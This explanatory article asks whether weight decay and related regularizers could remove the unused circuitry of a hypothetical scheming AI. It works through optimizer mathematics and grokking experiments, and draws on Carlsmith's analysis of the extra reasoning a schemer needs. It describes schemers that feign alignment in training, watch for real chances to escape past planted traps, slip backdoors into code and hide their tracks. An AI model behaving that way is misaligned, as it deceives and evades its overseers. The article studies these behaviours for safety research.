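# Weight decay and other explicit regularizers as pressure against unused computation in neural networks

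## What it means for training to remove unused computation

Regularization is any pressure that developers add to a neural network's training beyond the pressure to get the training examples right. They ordinarily use it to keep the network from fitting accidental features of its data. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every adjustable number in the network by a small fraction at each training step. Since at least 2022, some writers on AI safety have hoped that, by steadily shrinking whatever a network does not need, regularization might also gradually remove computation that is idle during training but would do harm later. They have in mind a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Whether any regularizer would have this effect depends on what it means for a network not to need a computation, which is not obvious.

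### Weights, circuits and schemers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they change only during training. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input.

Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network did on a batch of examples. (In reinforcement learning, where the network earns rewards for what it does, a low reward plays the same part.) Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have lowered the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. Then it does the same with fresh examples, many thousands of times. With weight decay, one step for a weight *w* looks like this:

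new *w* = *w* − η·*g* − η·λ·*w*

Here *g* is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight *w*. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the decay coefficient λ sets how strongly the weight shrinks. If the loss does not depend on *w*, *g* is zero and only the last term is left.

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a simple hand-made task did not require, leaving the circuit for that task. These circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits this readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, so for the largest models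 the idea of a circuit is still partly an idealization.

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to keep, and later act on, goals that the developers did not intend. Much of the literature calls this "deceptive alignment". Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines scheming a little more narrowly, as playing along with training in order to gain power later. He estimated a chance of about 25% that the standard training methods of the time would produce scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level. One of his reasons for comfort is that some pressures in training may work against schemers, and regularization may be one of them.

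### "Use it or lose it"

The plainest early statement of the claim is a reader's comment on Adam Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors* (2022), a post about models with hidden behaviours that training never triggers. The post proposed penalizing circuitry that training never exercises, and the reader asked whether plain weight decay might already have part of this effect, on a "use it or lose it" basis. A circuit needs weights of appreciable size, and if those weights don't affect the loss, the gradient will not stop decay from pushing them toward zero.

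Once a network has converged, useful and useless weights both have small gradients, so a snapshot of the gradients would not tell them apart. But when weight decay shrinks a useful weight, the loss rises, and the next gradient pushes the weight back. Shrinking a useless weight doesn't change the loss, so the next step shrinks it again. In this argument, a weight is "used" if changing it would make the outputs on training examples worse. This is separate from whether any arithmetic passes through the weight, and the two differ in some cases discussed below.

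*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) states the claim more exactly, in terms of directions rather than single weights. Once a network fits its training data, many weights can be changed together in certain directions without changing the training outputs, and weight decay removes weight along those directions. This happens only if nothing else maintains weight there, a condition that the comment took for granted. On modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), networks trained by ordinary backpropagation learned to solve sums they had never seen. Under feedback alignment, sign-SGD and some other rules that do not follow the true gradient of the loss, networks fitted the training sums but then stayed near zero accuracy on new ones for 15,000 passes through the data. The learning signals from such rules can maintain weight in directions that the loss does not constrain, which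 prevents weight decay from removing it.

Removal has been well studied in at least one case. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a "cleanup" phase in which a small network loses its memorized answers after a general solution has formed. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that only ever needs to earn reward in training might become a reward-seeker, because its other propensities go unexercised and "atrophy". They add that the model would be simpler without the circuitry that stops it from pursuing reward in circumstances that never arise. They list this as one consideration among several, some of which favour scheming.

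The first objection, raised in the same thread as the original comment, was that a model could escape this kind of pressure if every weight contributed to its ordinary work. The reader partly agreed, and said the more worrying sort of deception was a circuit that helps with the task and is also deceptive. The discussion then turned to a model that runs the test "am I in deployment?" in a different part of the network on each input, so that no fixed set of weights sits idle. The reader answered that the weights that determine where the test runs would themselves be surplus, and asked what in training would produce such a mechanism.

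The reply was that it might come about for innocent reasons. A network could learn something like an interpreter, general machinery that executes an internal program line by line. How long an early loop ran would then determine which weights handled a later condition. The weights in such a network would be in constant use even if a line of the program they run went unused. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the thread gave an example of such a network, but it shows that unused computation is different from unused weights, and weight decay acts only on weights.

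### Carlsmith's speed costs

A different argument against schemers starts from the amount of thinking they have to do. A model that simply wants to do its task can get on with it. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer may need:

- It must decide to play along, by reasoning from "I want this later" to "I should do well in training now".
- It must check whether the moment has come to escape or take over, and do so often and accurately enough to avoid the traps that people set for it.
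- It may also try to undermine its developers before then, for example by slipping backdoors into code, and must then cover its tracks.

The third kind is optional, and it directly reduces reward because the model no longer does only what training rewards. Researchers call the burden of the extra reasoning a "speed cost".

People who worry most about scheming tend to think this burden is light. Carlsmith agrees about the decision to play along, which he thinks a capable model could reach quite easily. He is less sure that the model could easily check whether an opportunity to stop playing along is real. If developers audit constantly and stage fake opportunities, real ones could be hard to tell from traps. He compares the problem to timing a coup in a state where the police constantly try to lure people into one. A schemer that thinks too much about the question risks doing worse at its task,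 which training would penalize.

He also tries to estimate how much computation the decision to play along uses. In his example, a network with 1,000 layers can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on a given input. If the decision takes at least ten of those steps, and the model does not begin the task until it has decided, then the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone to earning reward, or roughly one layer's worth.

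Carlsmith weighs this slowdown against the supposed advantage of schemers, which is that almost any long-term goal will do for them, so training can settle on a simple one. He estimates that pointing at a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The slowdown is a thousand times larger as a percentage, and he guesses that it matters more. The comparison is rough, as he acknowledges. One figure is a share of sequential steps and the other a share of parameters, and the rate at which training trades one for the other is unknown. The speed estimate also assumes that the model cannot scheme in parallel with its work and has no memory for storing the decision once it is made.

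His more important caution is that training may not optimize a model hard enough for tiny differences to matter, a shortfall he calls slack. A saving of 0.1% could easily be lost in the noise from other choices, such as how much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning or how early they stop training.

This caution has less force against weight decay than against the speed argument. Carlsmith separates properties that matter to training only because they contribute to reward from extra criteria, which count even when reward is equal. Speed matters mostly through its contribution to reward, while weight decay is an extra criterion, since developers write it into the update rule and it shrinks weights at every step, whether or not a smaller network gets more reward. Given enough steps, a difference too small to noticeably affect reward may still add up under decay.

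### Weight size and running time

A regularizer could penalize a model for the size of its weights or for the time it takes to reach an answer, and arguments about scheming often conflate the two. Weight decay penalizes only the size of the weights. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each piece of text through all of its layers regardless of its weights. A large table of memorized answers can be quick to use but incur a large weight penalty, while a long deliberation can incur a small one if it reuses the same few circuits.

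A speed prior is a built-in preference for programs that finish in fewer steps. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that such a preference would disfavour deceptive programs, since computation is a limited resource that programs use up as they run. It is uncertain how this carries over to neural networks. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that the idea fits general models of computation, such as Turing machines and circuits of logic gates, more directly than it fits networks.

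Running time is hard to penalize partly because a network has no single measure of it. Within one forward pass, the number of layers limits the sequential steps, and a model that stays under that limit may face no further pressure to use fewer. When a model writes out its reasoning, developers can penalize length, but that penalty comes through the reward. This distinction appears in a comment exchange under Mallen and Shlegeris's post, where the person replying acknowledges that gradient descent may also have some inherent bias toward shorter chains of computation.

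Penalties on complexity and on computation can favor different models. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk arguing that scheming is the likely default, Evan Hubinger (2022) was asked whether a schemer must be more complex, since it has to model its training as well as its own goal. He answered that it has to use more compute but is not more complex. Such a model does not need to store a description of what its developers want, because it works that out when needed from knowledge of the world that any capable model must have. The result exists only in its activations.

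Carlsmith makes a related point about a model's decision to play along with training. The model could store the conclusion "do well in training", which uses weights but saves steps, or derive it each time, which uses steps but perhaps no extra weights. Time pressure would favour storing it, whereas weight decay, if it made any difference here, would favour deriving it, which is the opposite of what someone relying on time pressure would hope for.

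Hubinger's answer holds only if the extra reasoning runs on circuits that the model has anyway. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that some of this reasoning needs its own circuits, in which case the extra computation also uses extra weights, which weight decay can act on. Everything that follows depends on how much of a schemer's reasoning uses weights that serve no other purpose, and theory alone does not settle that question.

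### Three parts of a schemer

One can divide a hypothetical schemer's machinery into three parts: the representation of its goal, the inference from that goal to good behaviour in training, and the check for a chance to defect together with the defecting behaviour itself. A real network may not divide so neatly. In *Clean vs messy goal directedness*, another part of his report, Carlsmith observes that people have something like a general reasoning engine that can take on an arbitrary task, but that local habits and impulses seem to drive much of what they do, and a network could be just as mixed. The division still makes it easier to ask what decay could affect, because "unused" applies to each part quite differently.

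A schemer's inference that it should do well in training produces the outputs that training rewards. Many people would still call it surplus, because an honest model does without it. If decay weakens the inference, the model starts to pursue its own goal openly, the loss rises, and the gradient strengthens the inference again. Decay alone cannot remove it while the model has no other route to the same behaviour. Carlsmith mentions one such route, in which the model stores the conclusion "do well in training" and that conclusion begins to drive good behaviour by itself. Training might then fix the conclusion in place and remove the goals that led to it. If so, the inference would be unused in the strict sense, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

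The gradient supports a schemer having some long-term goal, because its inference starts from one, but doesn't favour any particular goal. Hubinger points out that a schemer that wants gold coins and one that wants paperclips behave identically in training. Their loss is therefore the same, and only regularization can move the goal from one to the other.

A schemer waiting for an opening cannot know which input will provide one, so it may well check for one on every input. *Training trace priors and speed priors* describes the simplest form of the decision to defect as a logic gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment. This gate is active throughout training, but it counts as unused for the purposes of weight decay because a constant False would work equally well on every training example.

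That conclusion depends largely on the model's default behaviour. If the model behaves well unless the check fires, losing the check leaves only the good behaviour, so nothing resists the decay. If the model defects unless the check finds signs of training, a weakened check lets bad behaviour through during training, and the gradient restores the check. Training may also preserve the knowledge behind the check, because telling a test from real use draws on an understanding of people and computers that a model needs for plenty of honest work.

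The defecting behaviour best fits "use it or lose it". It is a dormant branch that affects outputs only under conditions that training never presents, so the loss does nothing to maintain any weights that serve it alone. But there may be few such weights. Another commenter on Jermyn's post imagined a network that learns addition from a few sums such as 1+3 and 2+5, always single digits in ascending order, and later answers 12 when given 10+2. The network has never seen an input like that, but it may be running exactly the procedure it learned in training. Defection could work the same way. If a schemer plans its takeover with the circuits it uses to plan everything else, weight decay would have very little dormant weight to shrink.

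## How a norm penalty acts on a circuit

A dormant branch may have few weights of its own, but the optimizer changes each of them at every training step. A short calculation shows what happens to these weights and how little support from the gradient a weight needs to survive. The second result may matter more for arguments about scheming, because much of a schemer's machinery would get some support.

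### The L2 penalty and AdamW

The simplest norm penalty, the L2 penalty, adds the squared weights to the loss:

penalized loss = loss + (λ/2) · (sum of *w*² over all weights)

The slope of the added term with respect to any one weight is λ·*w*. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the slope, so it subtracts an extra η·λ·*w*, which is the decay term in the update given earlier. An L2 penalty and weight decay are therefore equivalent under plain gradient descent.

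Developers rarely train language models that way. Most use Adam or an optimizer descended from it, which gives every weight its own step size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of recent squared gradients. It then moves the weight against the gradient by the learning rate times

*u* = *m* / (√*v* + ε)

The square root of *v* is the typical magnitude of that weight's gradient, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The ratio *u* is the normalized update. If a weight's gradient is the same on every batch, *u* is 1 or −1, however small the gradient is. If the gradient's sign varies at random, *u* fluctuates around zero.

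Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the L2 penalty and weight decay come apart under Adam. The penalty enters through the gradient, so Adam divides it by √*v* along with everything else. A weight with large gradients then gets relatively little shrinkage and a weight with small gradients gets a lot. They proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay in this setting. Their fix, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the ratio:

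new *w* = *w* − η·*u* − η·λ·*w*

Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction per step. This change cut test error on image classification by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter's version did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, but the major software libraries do (Wang and Aitchison, 2024, *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*). The formula above follows the libraries.

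AdamW shrinks idle weights more slowly than Adam with an L2 penalty does. If the loss does not depend on a weight, the weight's only gradient under Adam with L2 is the penalty's, λ·*w*. Adam divides that gradient by its typical size, so the weight moves toward zero at roughly the full learning rate, almost regardless of λ. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would be mostly gone within a few hundred steps. Under AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1, the same weight would take tens of thousands of steps. This is a reason to prefer Adam with L2 when the main goal is to remove idle weights.

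### A weight with no gradient

If a weight's gradient is exactly zero, *u* is zero as well, and each AdamW step multiplies the weight by (1 − η·λ). After *t* steps at a constant learning rate, a weight that started at *w*₀ has become

*w*₀ · (1 − η·λ)^*t* ≈ *w*₀ · e^(−η·λ·*t*)

An unsupported weight falls to about 37% of its size in 1/(η·λ) steps, called the decay timescale, and to about 5% in three times as many, but it never reaches zero. At the settings in the example above, the timescale is about 33,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which also slows the decay. Over any run of steps, the weight's size is then multiplied by about e^(−S), where S, the cumulative decay, is the sum of η·λ over those steps. The cumulative decay over the remaining steps therefore limits how much more the weight can shrink.

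A circuit's output can fall faster than its weights. If a signal passes through three decaying weights in a row, the output is proportional to their product. After one timescale, each weight has fallen to 37% of its initial value, and the output has fallen to 0.37³, or about 5%, of its initial value. A deep dormant branch should therefore fade sooner than a shallow one if nothing further along rescales the signal.

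Gradients of exactly zero are probably uncommon, though. A neuron that is off for every training input gives its incoming weights no gradient only if its output when off is exactly zero. Many language models use smooth activation functions whose output in that region is merely small, so the weights still receive a small gradient. This would hardly matter under plain gradient descent. But Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, so small gradients move a weight about as far as large ones do, unless they are as small as ε, the constant Adam adds to the divisor.

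### How little support a weight needs

A weight holds its average size when the pull from the gradient cancels the decay. Setting the average change in the AdamW update to zero gives

|average *u*| = λ·|*w*|

with the pull directed away from zero. For a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a weight of 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.002. A mean gradient of about 0.2% of its typical magnitude is enough to keep the weight where it is. If every batch pushed the weight up or down by the same amount, it would be enough for 501 pushes in every 1,000 to go up.

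The learning rate does not appear in this condition. It affects how fast a weight reaches its resting size but not the size itself. Wang and Aitchison derive the same relation by rewriting the AdamW update to show that each weight is a moving average of its recent normalized updates, with the sign reversed, divided by λ. The average covers roughly one decay timescale, so a weight is large if its recent updates mostly agreed with one another. If they agreed perfectly, the weight would grow to 1/λ, which is 10 in the example and 500 times the weight that a 0.2% bias sustains.

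The consistency of a gradient matters much more than its absolute size. If a circuit's contribution to the loss became a thousand times smaller and all its gradients shrank in proportion, its normalized updates would stay the same. This bears on Carlsmith's point about slack, the worry that training may not optimize hard enough for tiny differences to matter. A tiny but consistent reduction in loss could be enough to sustain a schemer's reasoning against decay, and a tiny but consistent increase could be enough to remove it, with or without a regularizer. However, a weight that serves many purposes receives gradients from all of them, and a small, steady gradient from one purpose may be much less than 0.2% of the total.

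Rare use can also be enough to sustain a weight against decay. Suppose a weight gets no gradient except on an occasional batch, which always pushes it away from zero. By the time that batch arrives, *v* has fallen almost to zero, so Adam makes an unusually large move. With the default averaging constants in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm (0.9 for *m* and 0.999 for *v*), one such batch moves the weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. Decay removes only 0.002 times the learning rate per step from a weight of 0.02, so one useful batch in about 16,000 would sustain it. If the constant for *v* is 0.95, which shortens its memory, the figure is closer to one in 3,000. These numbers are idealized, since real gradients between uses are seldom zero, but they suggest that computation has to be very nearly unused before decay can remove it.

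### The noise floor

Now suppose that a weight's gradients are pure noise, with no tendency in either direction. Decay keeps shrinking the weight while random pushes keep knocking it away from zero. If each push is independent and has a typical size of η, the average of *w*² changes at each step as follows:

new average of *w*² = (1 − η·λ)² · (old average of *w*²) + η²

There is no cross term because a random push is as likely to point toward zero as away from it. The old and new averages are equal when *w*² is about η/(2λ), so the weight settles at a typical size of

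√(η / 2λ)

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derived this in *Rotational Equilibrium* for a vector of *C* weights, whose length settles near √(η·*C*/2λ). With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, the floor for a single weight is 0.039, about twice the size of the weight in the earlier examples. An idle weight can therefore easily end up larger than it started.

Real updates are not independent, because *m* averages over several steps. The averaging shrinks each update but also makes neighbouring updates point in similar directions, and in Kosson and colleagues' calculation the two effects cancel. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, obtain the same floor by tracking the overlap between successive updates. In their formula, 18/19 of the growth in squared weight size comes from that overlap at the common averaging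 constant of 0.9. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) neglects the overlap in its version of the recurrence, which would make the estimated floor about four times too low at the same constant.

The overlap may also explain a result that seems to conflict with Kosson and colleagues' geometric picture, in which perpendicular contributions balance the decay. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, trained an image model with a modified AdamW that prevented the part of each update perpendicular to the current weights from adding to their overall size. Accuracy was 77.15% against 77.45%, and the weight sizes barely changed. Chou concludes that the geometry is probably unimportant. But Kosson and colleagues add up everything that one gradient contributes over many steps, whereas Chou altered single updates. If nearly all the growth comes from overlap, the alteration should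 have had little effect. Chou also derives the same steady-state size, assuming only that updates become independent of the weights.

For unused computation, the information a weight holds matters more than its size. Under random gradients, a weight after *t* steps equals its original value times e^(−η·λ·*t*) plus a random part that has built up since. A weight that began at 0.02 retains about 0.007 of its original value after one timescale, when the random part is typically around 0.036. The weight has grown even though most of its original value is gone, so tracking only its size would not reveal the decay. Kosson and colleagues describe the same process for a whole weight vector, whose length stays constant while its direction keeps turning, and call this steady state rotational equilibrium. At the settings used here, their formula gives a turn of about a tenth of a degree per step.

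A circuit spread over many weights lasts longer than this suggests, because its pattern adds up across the weights while random drift mostly cancels. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 weights of 0.02 each. Its original strength, measured along its pattern, is 0.02 × √10,000, or 2, while the drift along that pattern is still only about 0.039. Decay would take about four timescales to shrink the pattern to the level of the drift. The circuit might fail well before then, because drift also adds noise in every other direction, and how much that noise matters depends on the inputs.

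The floor falls with the learning rate, but the weights can lag behind it. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares measured weight sizes with the prediction as it changes during training, using Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. Under ordinary decay, the typical weight fell by about 60% from its peak. The prediction held until around step 300,000, after which too little decay remained for the weights to shrink as fast as predicted. Lowering the decay with the square of the learning rate instead keeps the size of the weights nearly constant, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* has a rule of this form. This rule also weakens the pressure on idle weights. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to zero, the squared rule applies a quarter less cumulative decay than the ordinary one.

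### When the size of the weights makes no difference

In many networks, the overall size of a block of weights doesn't affect the output, because a normalization layer rescales the activations that reach it to a standard size. Doubling every weight in the matrix just before that layer would leave the layer's output unchanged. Such weights are called scale-invariant. Wen and colleagues remark that this makes weight decay puzzling as a regularizer, because penalizing a quantity that doesn't affect the loss can't be the main reason training improves.

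Decay acts on these weights mostly as a second learning rate. A step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one, so by keeping weights short, decay keeps their direction changing quickly. Kosson and colleagues tested this by holding the length of each weight vector fixed and turning it at the predicted rate, without decay. A small GPT-2 language model trained this way reached a loss of 3.18, the same as with ordinary AdamW, compared with 3.21 when they only switched decay off. Wen and colleagues trained two language models with the same product of learning rate and decay coefficient, but one had twice the learning rate of the other. The loss curves nearly coincided even though some attention weights in one model were about twice as large. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) likewise find that decay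 stabilizes how fast the internal representations of language models change. When developers tune decay for these benefits, the best setting may not be good for removing idle circuits.

Smaller scale-invariant weights also receive larger gradients, because a step of the same size changes their direction more. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a steady gradient-to-weight ratio of √(2λ/η), with lengths measured in AdamW's norm. This ratio rises as the learning rate η falls, so a growing gradient late in training is not evidence that the network has started to use something new.

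Scale invariance does not protect an idle weight in a block whose other weights are useful. If the useful weights keep their size while the idle ones shrink, the idle ones make up a smaller share of the block, and normalization does not change that share. But if an idle circuit has its own normalization layer and everything feeding that layer shrinks together, the layer scales it all back up. The signal then stays at full strength until the weights are so small that the constant the layer uses to prevent division by zero dominates the calculation. Some language models, including most of those that Wen and colleagues trained, normalize the queries and keys that determine which earlier words an attention head looks at. An idle head in such a model could keep its attention pattern this way, although its output weights would still shrink.

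It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that many weight matrices in modern language models are only approximately scale-invariant, and Chou notes that most layers in the Llama 3 design are not immediately followed by normalization.

Idle weights may shrink even without weight decay. Wen and colleagues propose an optimizer wrapper called Hyperball, which rescales each weight matrix to a fixed norm after every step. Updates tend to increase the norm, so the rescaling usually shrinks every entry slightly, and an entry with no gradient gets no update to offset the shrinkage. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW with ordinary decay needed 20–30% more data to match the loss of the best Hyperball version.

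### Why multiplied layers favour fewer circuits

An L2 penalty by itself gives a network many small weights. It pushes each weight toward zero in proportion to the weight's size, so the push fades as the weight approaches zero. Squaring also makes the penalty smaller when several weights share the same work. If two weights add together, a pair of 0.5s has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. To get weights of exactly zero, statisticians usually use an L1 penalty instead, which penalizes absolute values and pushes just as hard on small weights as on large ones.

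When weights multiply, an L2 penalty on them acts like an L1 penalty on their product. Suppose a signal passes through a weight *a* and then a weight *b*, giving the path a strength of *s* = *a*·*b*. The penalty *a*² + *b*² is smallest when both weights equal √*s*, where it comes to 2*s*, so it rises in proportion to strength, as it does under L1. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends this to *D* multiplied factors, where the penalty on the product grows as *s* to the power 2/*D*. With three factors, one path of strength 1 has a penalty of 3, while two paths of strength 0.5 have a combined penalty of about 3.8, so concentrating the strength in one path now gives a smaller penalty than splitting it.

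In ordinary networks, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay on such a network amounts to a penalty that favours few active connections. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) considers two matrices that multiply directly. Decay on both matrices acts like a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions, so it favours a product with few such directions. This correspondence held closely throughout training in the image networks the paper examines.

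These derivations describe the minimum of a loss with an L2 penalty. AdamW does not minimize exactly this loss, and gradient noise keeps weights from reaching exactly zero. In practice, a few circuits in a sparse network have nearly all the strength, and the remaining weights are small and random.

### Competition between circuits with the same outputs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply the same mathematics to whole circuits. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces an equally strong output with a smaller weight norm. They wanted to explain why small networks sometimes switch from memorized answers to a general solution, but their Theorem D.4 covers any set of circuits that can substitute for one another.

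The theorem supposes that several circuits produce identical outputs on the training data. Circuit *i* has a norm of *P*ᵢ when it runs at a standard strength, and training can scale its strength *w*ᵢ up or down. In a simple stack of κ layers, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by *c* to the power κ. Running circuit *i* at strength *w*ᵢ therefore takes a norm of *w*ᵢ^(1/κ)·*P*ᵢ, and the total loss is

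training loss + (α/2) · (sum over circuits of (*w*ᵢ^(1/κ)·*P*ᵢ)²)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the circuits have identical outputs, the training loss depends only on their total strength. The penalty alone determines how that total is divided among them.

At the global minimum, a circuit that is less efficient than the best one gets zero weight if the depth exponent κ is at least 2. If κ is below 2, every circuit gets some weight, in proportion to *P*ᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). This is because each circuit's penalty grows as *w*ᵢ^(2/κ). When κ is below 2, each extra unit of weight on a circuit adds more penalty than the last, and the first small amount on an unused circuit adds almost none. When κ is above 2, each extra unit adds less penalty than the last, so the total penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the weight.

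Varma and colleagues simulate two circuits with norms of 1 and 2 and a depth exponent of 1.2. The exponent in the formula is then 2 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 3. Since 2³ = 8, the higher-norm circuit has one eighth of the other's weight at the minimum, or a ninth of the total. The total penalty is about 7.5% lower than it would be if the lower-norm circuit had all the weight, so in this case the norm penalty actively maintains the less efficient circuit.

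The outcome depends heavily on κ. For a few values of κ, the table uses the formula to give the less efficient circuit's weight as a fraction of the more efficient circuit's weight.

| Depth exponent κ | Costlier circuit has 10% more norm | Costlier circuit has twice the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1.8 | 18% | 0.0004% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

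κ is hard to determine for a transformer because signals can bypass layers as well as pass through them, and normalization changes how the output responds to the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues chose the value 1.2 for an illustration and did not measure it in a trained model.

The theorem also assumes that the circuits are separable, each with its own weights, so that their squared norms add. If a scheming circuit shares most of its weights with ordinary planning, it increases the penalty only through the norm it adds, which could be close to zero.

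The requirement that training outputs be identical is also demanding. An honest circuit and a scheming one might nearly meet it if the scheming circuit imitates the honest one perfectly during training. But if their outputs differ consistently, the training loss also affects which circuit is favored, and under AdamW even a small difference can outweigh decay. The theorem does not cover a dormant branch, which contributes nothing to the training outputs and so cannot substitute for another circuit. The earlier results for weights with no gradient or only random gradients apply instead.

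The theorem describes a global minimum, which training may never reach. In the simulation, the less efficient circuit formed first, and the more efficient one began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 before largely replacing it. That simulation set κ to 1.2, where a new circuit's first bit of strength adds little to the penalty. With κ above 2, the first bit adds the most, so a network that relies entirely on the less efficient circuit is in a local minimum, because moving strength to the more efficient circuit raises the penalty before lowering it. Gradient descent could get stuck there. The theorem's strongest prediction, complete removal, thus mostly concerns networks where the circuit that forms first has an advantage that the theorem leaves out. If a scheming circuit formed before an honest one that was only slightly more efficient, a norm penalty might never remove the scheming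 circuit.

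## Experiments on small networks that shed memorized solutions

Researchers can watch one circuit replace another, at least in networks small enough to analyze in detail. Most of this work concerns grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, fails on everything else for thousands of steps, and then fairly suddenly starts getting new examples right. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Training accuracy is perfect long before the change, so the change can't come from correcting wrong answers on the training set. A norm penalty is an obvious candidate cause because it keeps acting on the weights after the network has fitted its data.

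### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and no normalization layers. Its task was modular addition, with sums that wrap around at 113, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set, under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1. These settings give a decay timescale of 1,000 steps, compared with about 33,000 in the earlier example with a decay coefficient of 0.1.

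The network ended up adding by rotation. It places each number on a circle and uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*. It then scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which is largest when *c* is correct. The whole number *k* is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. A single frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up five such waves, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

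Nanda and colleagues used these five key frequencies to track the rule and the memorized answers separately. They broke the network's outputs into waves of every frequency. The restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the rule improves. The excluded loss is the loss on training examples when they delete only the key frequencies. Memorized answers spread over all the frequencies, so this deletion hardly affects them, and the excluded loss stays low for as long as the network relies on them.

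Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized its training answers. The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, and the key frequencies did nothing useful. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training loss stayed low and the test loss stayed high, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, which means that the network was shifting from memory to the rule to produce its training answers. The sum of the squared weights also fell. During the cleanup phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, this sum dropped sharply and the test loss finally fell. The network had formed the rule well before this, but leftover memorized answers had been spoiling its output on new sums.

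The middle phase lasted eight decay timescales, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink a weight to about 0.03% of its size. Yet at the end of the phase, the memorized answers were still strong enough to keep the test loss high. The gradient must have been maintaining them, so decay alone did not set the timing. They weakened as the network relied more on the rule, and less on memorization, to fit the training examples.

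Without weight decay, the network in this experiment never generalized. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rule's circuit did not form at all. Weaker decay made grokking slower. So decay seems to help the rule's circuit form, as well as remove the memorized solution.

Grokking also needs a limited dataset. On five-digit addition, a network restricted to 700 sums grokked, but a network that got new random sums at every step improved on training and test sums together, with no memorizing phase. A network that rarely sees an example twice has less to memorize, so it has less of a memorized solution to shed.

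### What cleanup removed and what it left

Cleanup left some residue in the network's output. When Nanda and colleagues took the finished network and deleted every component of its output outside the key frequencies, the loss fell by another 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Four repeat runs gave reductions of 70% to 74%. The absolute change is tiny, since the network already assigned more than 99.9999% probability to the right answers. The residue could be leftover memorization or imprecision in the rule's own circuit, and deleting it does not show which. But training had continued for 26 decay timescales after cleanup ended, so the weights behind the residue were probably not idle. Theorem D.4 also predicts some residue for a depth exponent below 2.

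The memorized answers were also in use, affecting the output on every training example until a circuit that produced the same output with less weight replaced them. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay can remove a circuit once another circuit can do the same thing with less weight. It does not test what happens to a circuit that has no function in training and no competing circuit. The gradients also lacked the batch-to-batch noise of language-model training, because every step used the full training set.

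### Efficiency and the size of the dataset

Varma and colleagues tested their efficiency explanation on the same task. Memorizing should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because a memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each new training example. A rule that already gives the correct answer for a new example needs no extra weight, so its efficiency should not fall.

To check this, they needed networks that used only one of the two methods. They got pure memorizers by training on random labels, which follow no rule. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output had the trigonometric form. At a given strength of output, the memorizers' weight norm rose with dataset size, while the weight norm of the networks using the rule stayed flat. Results varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorizers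 were more efficient than the rule.

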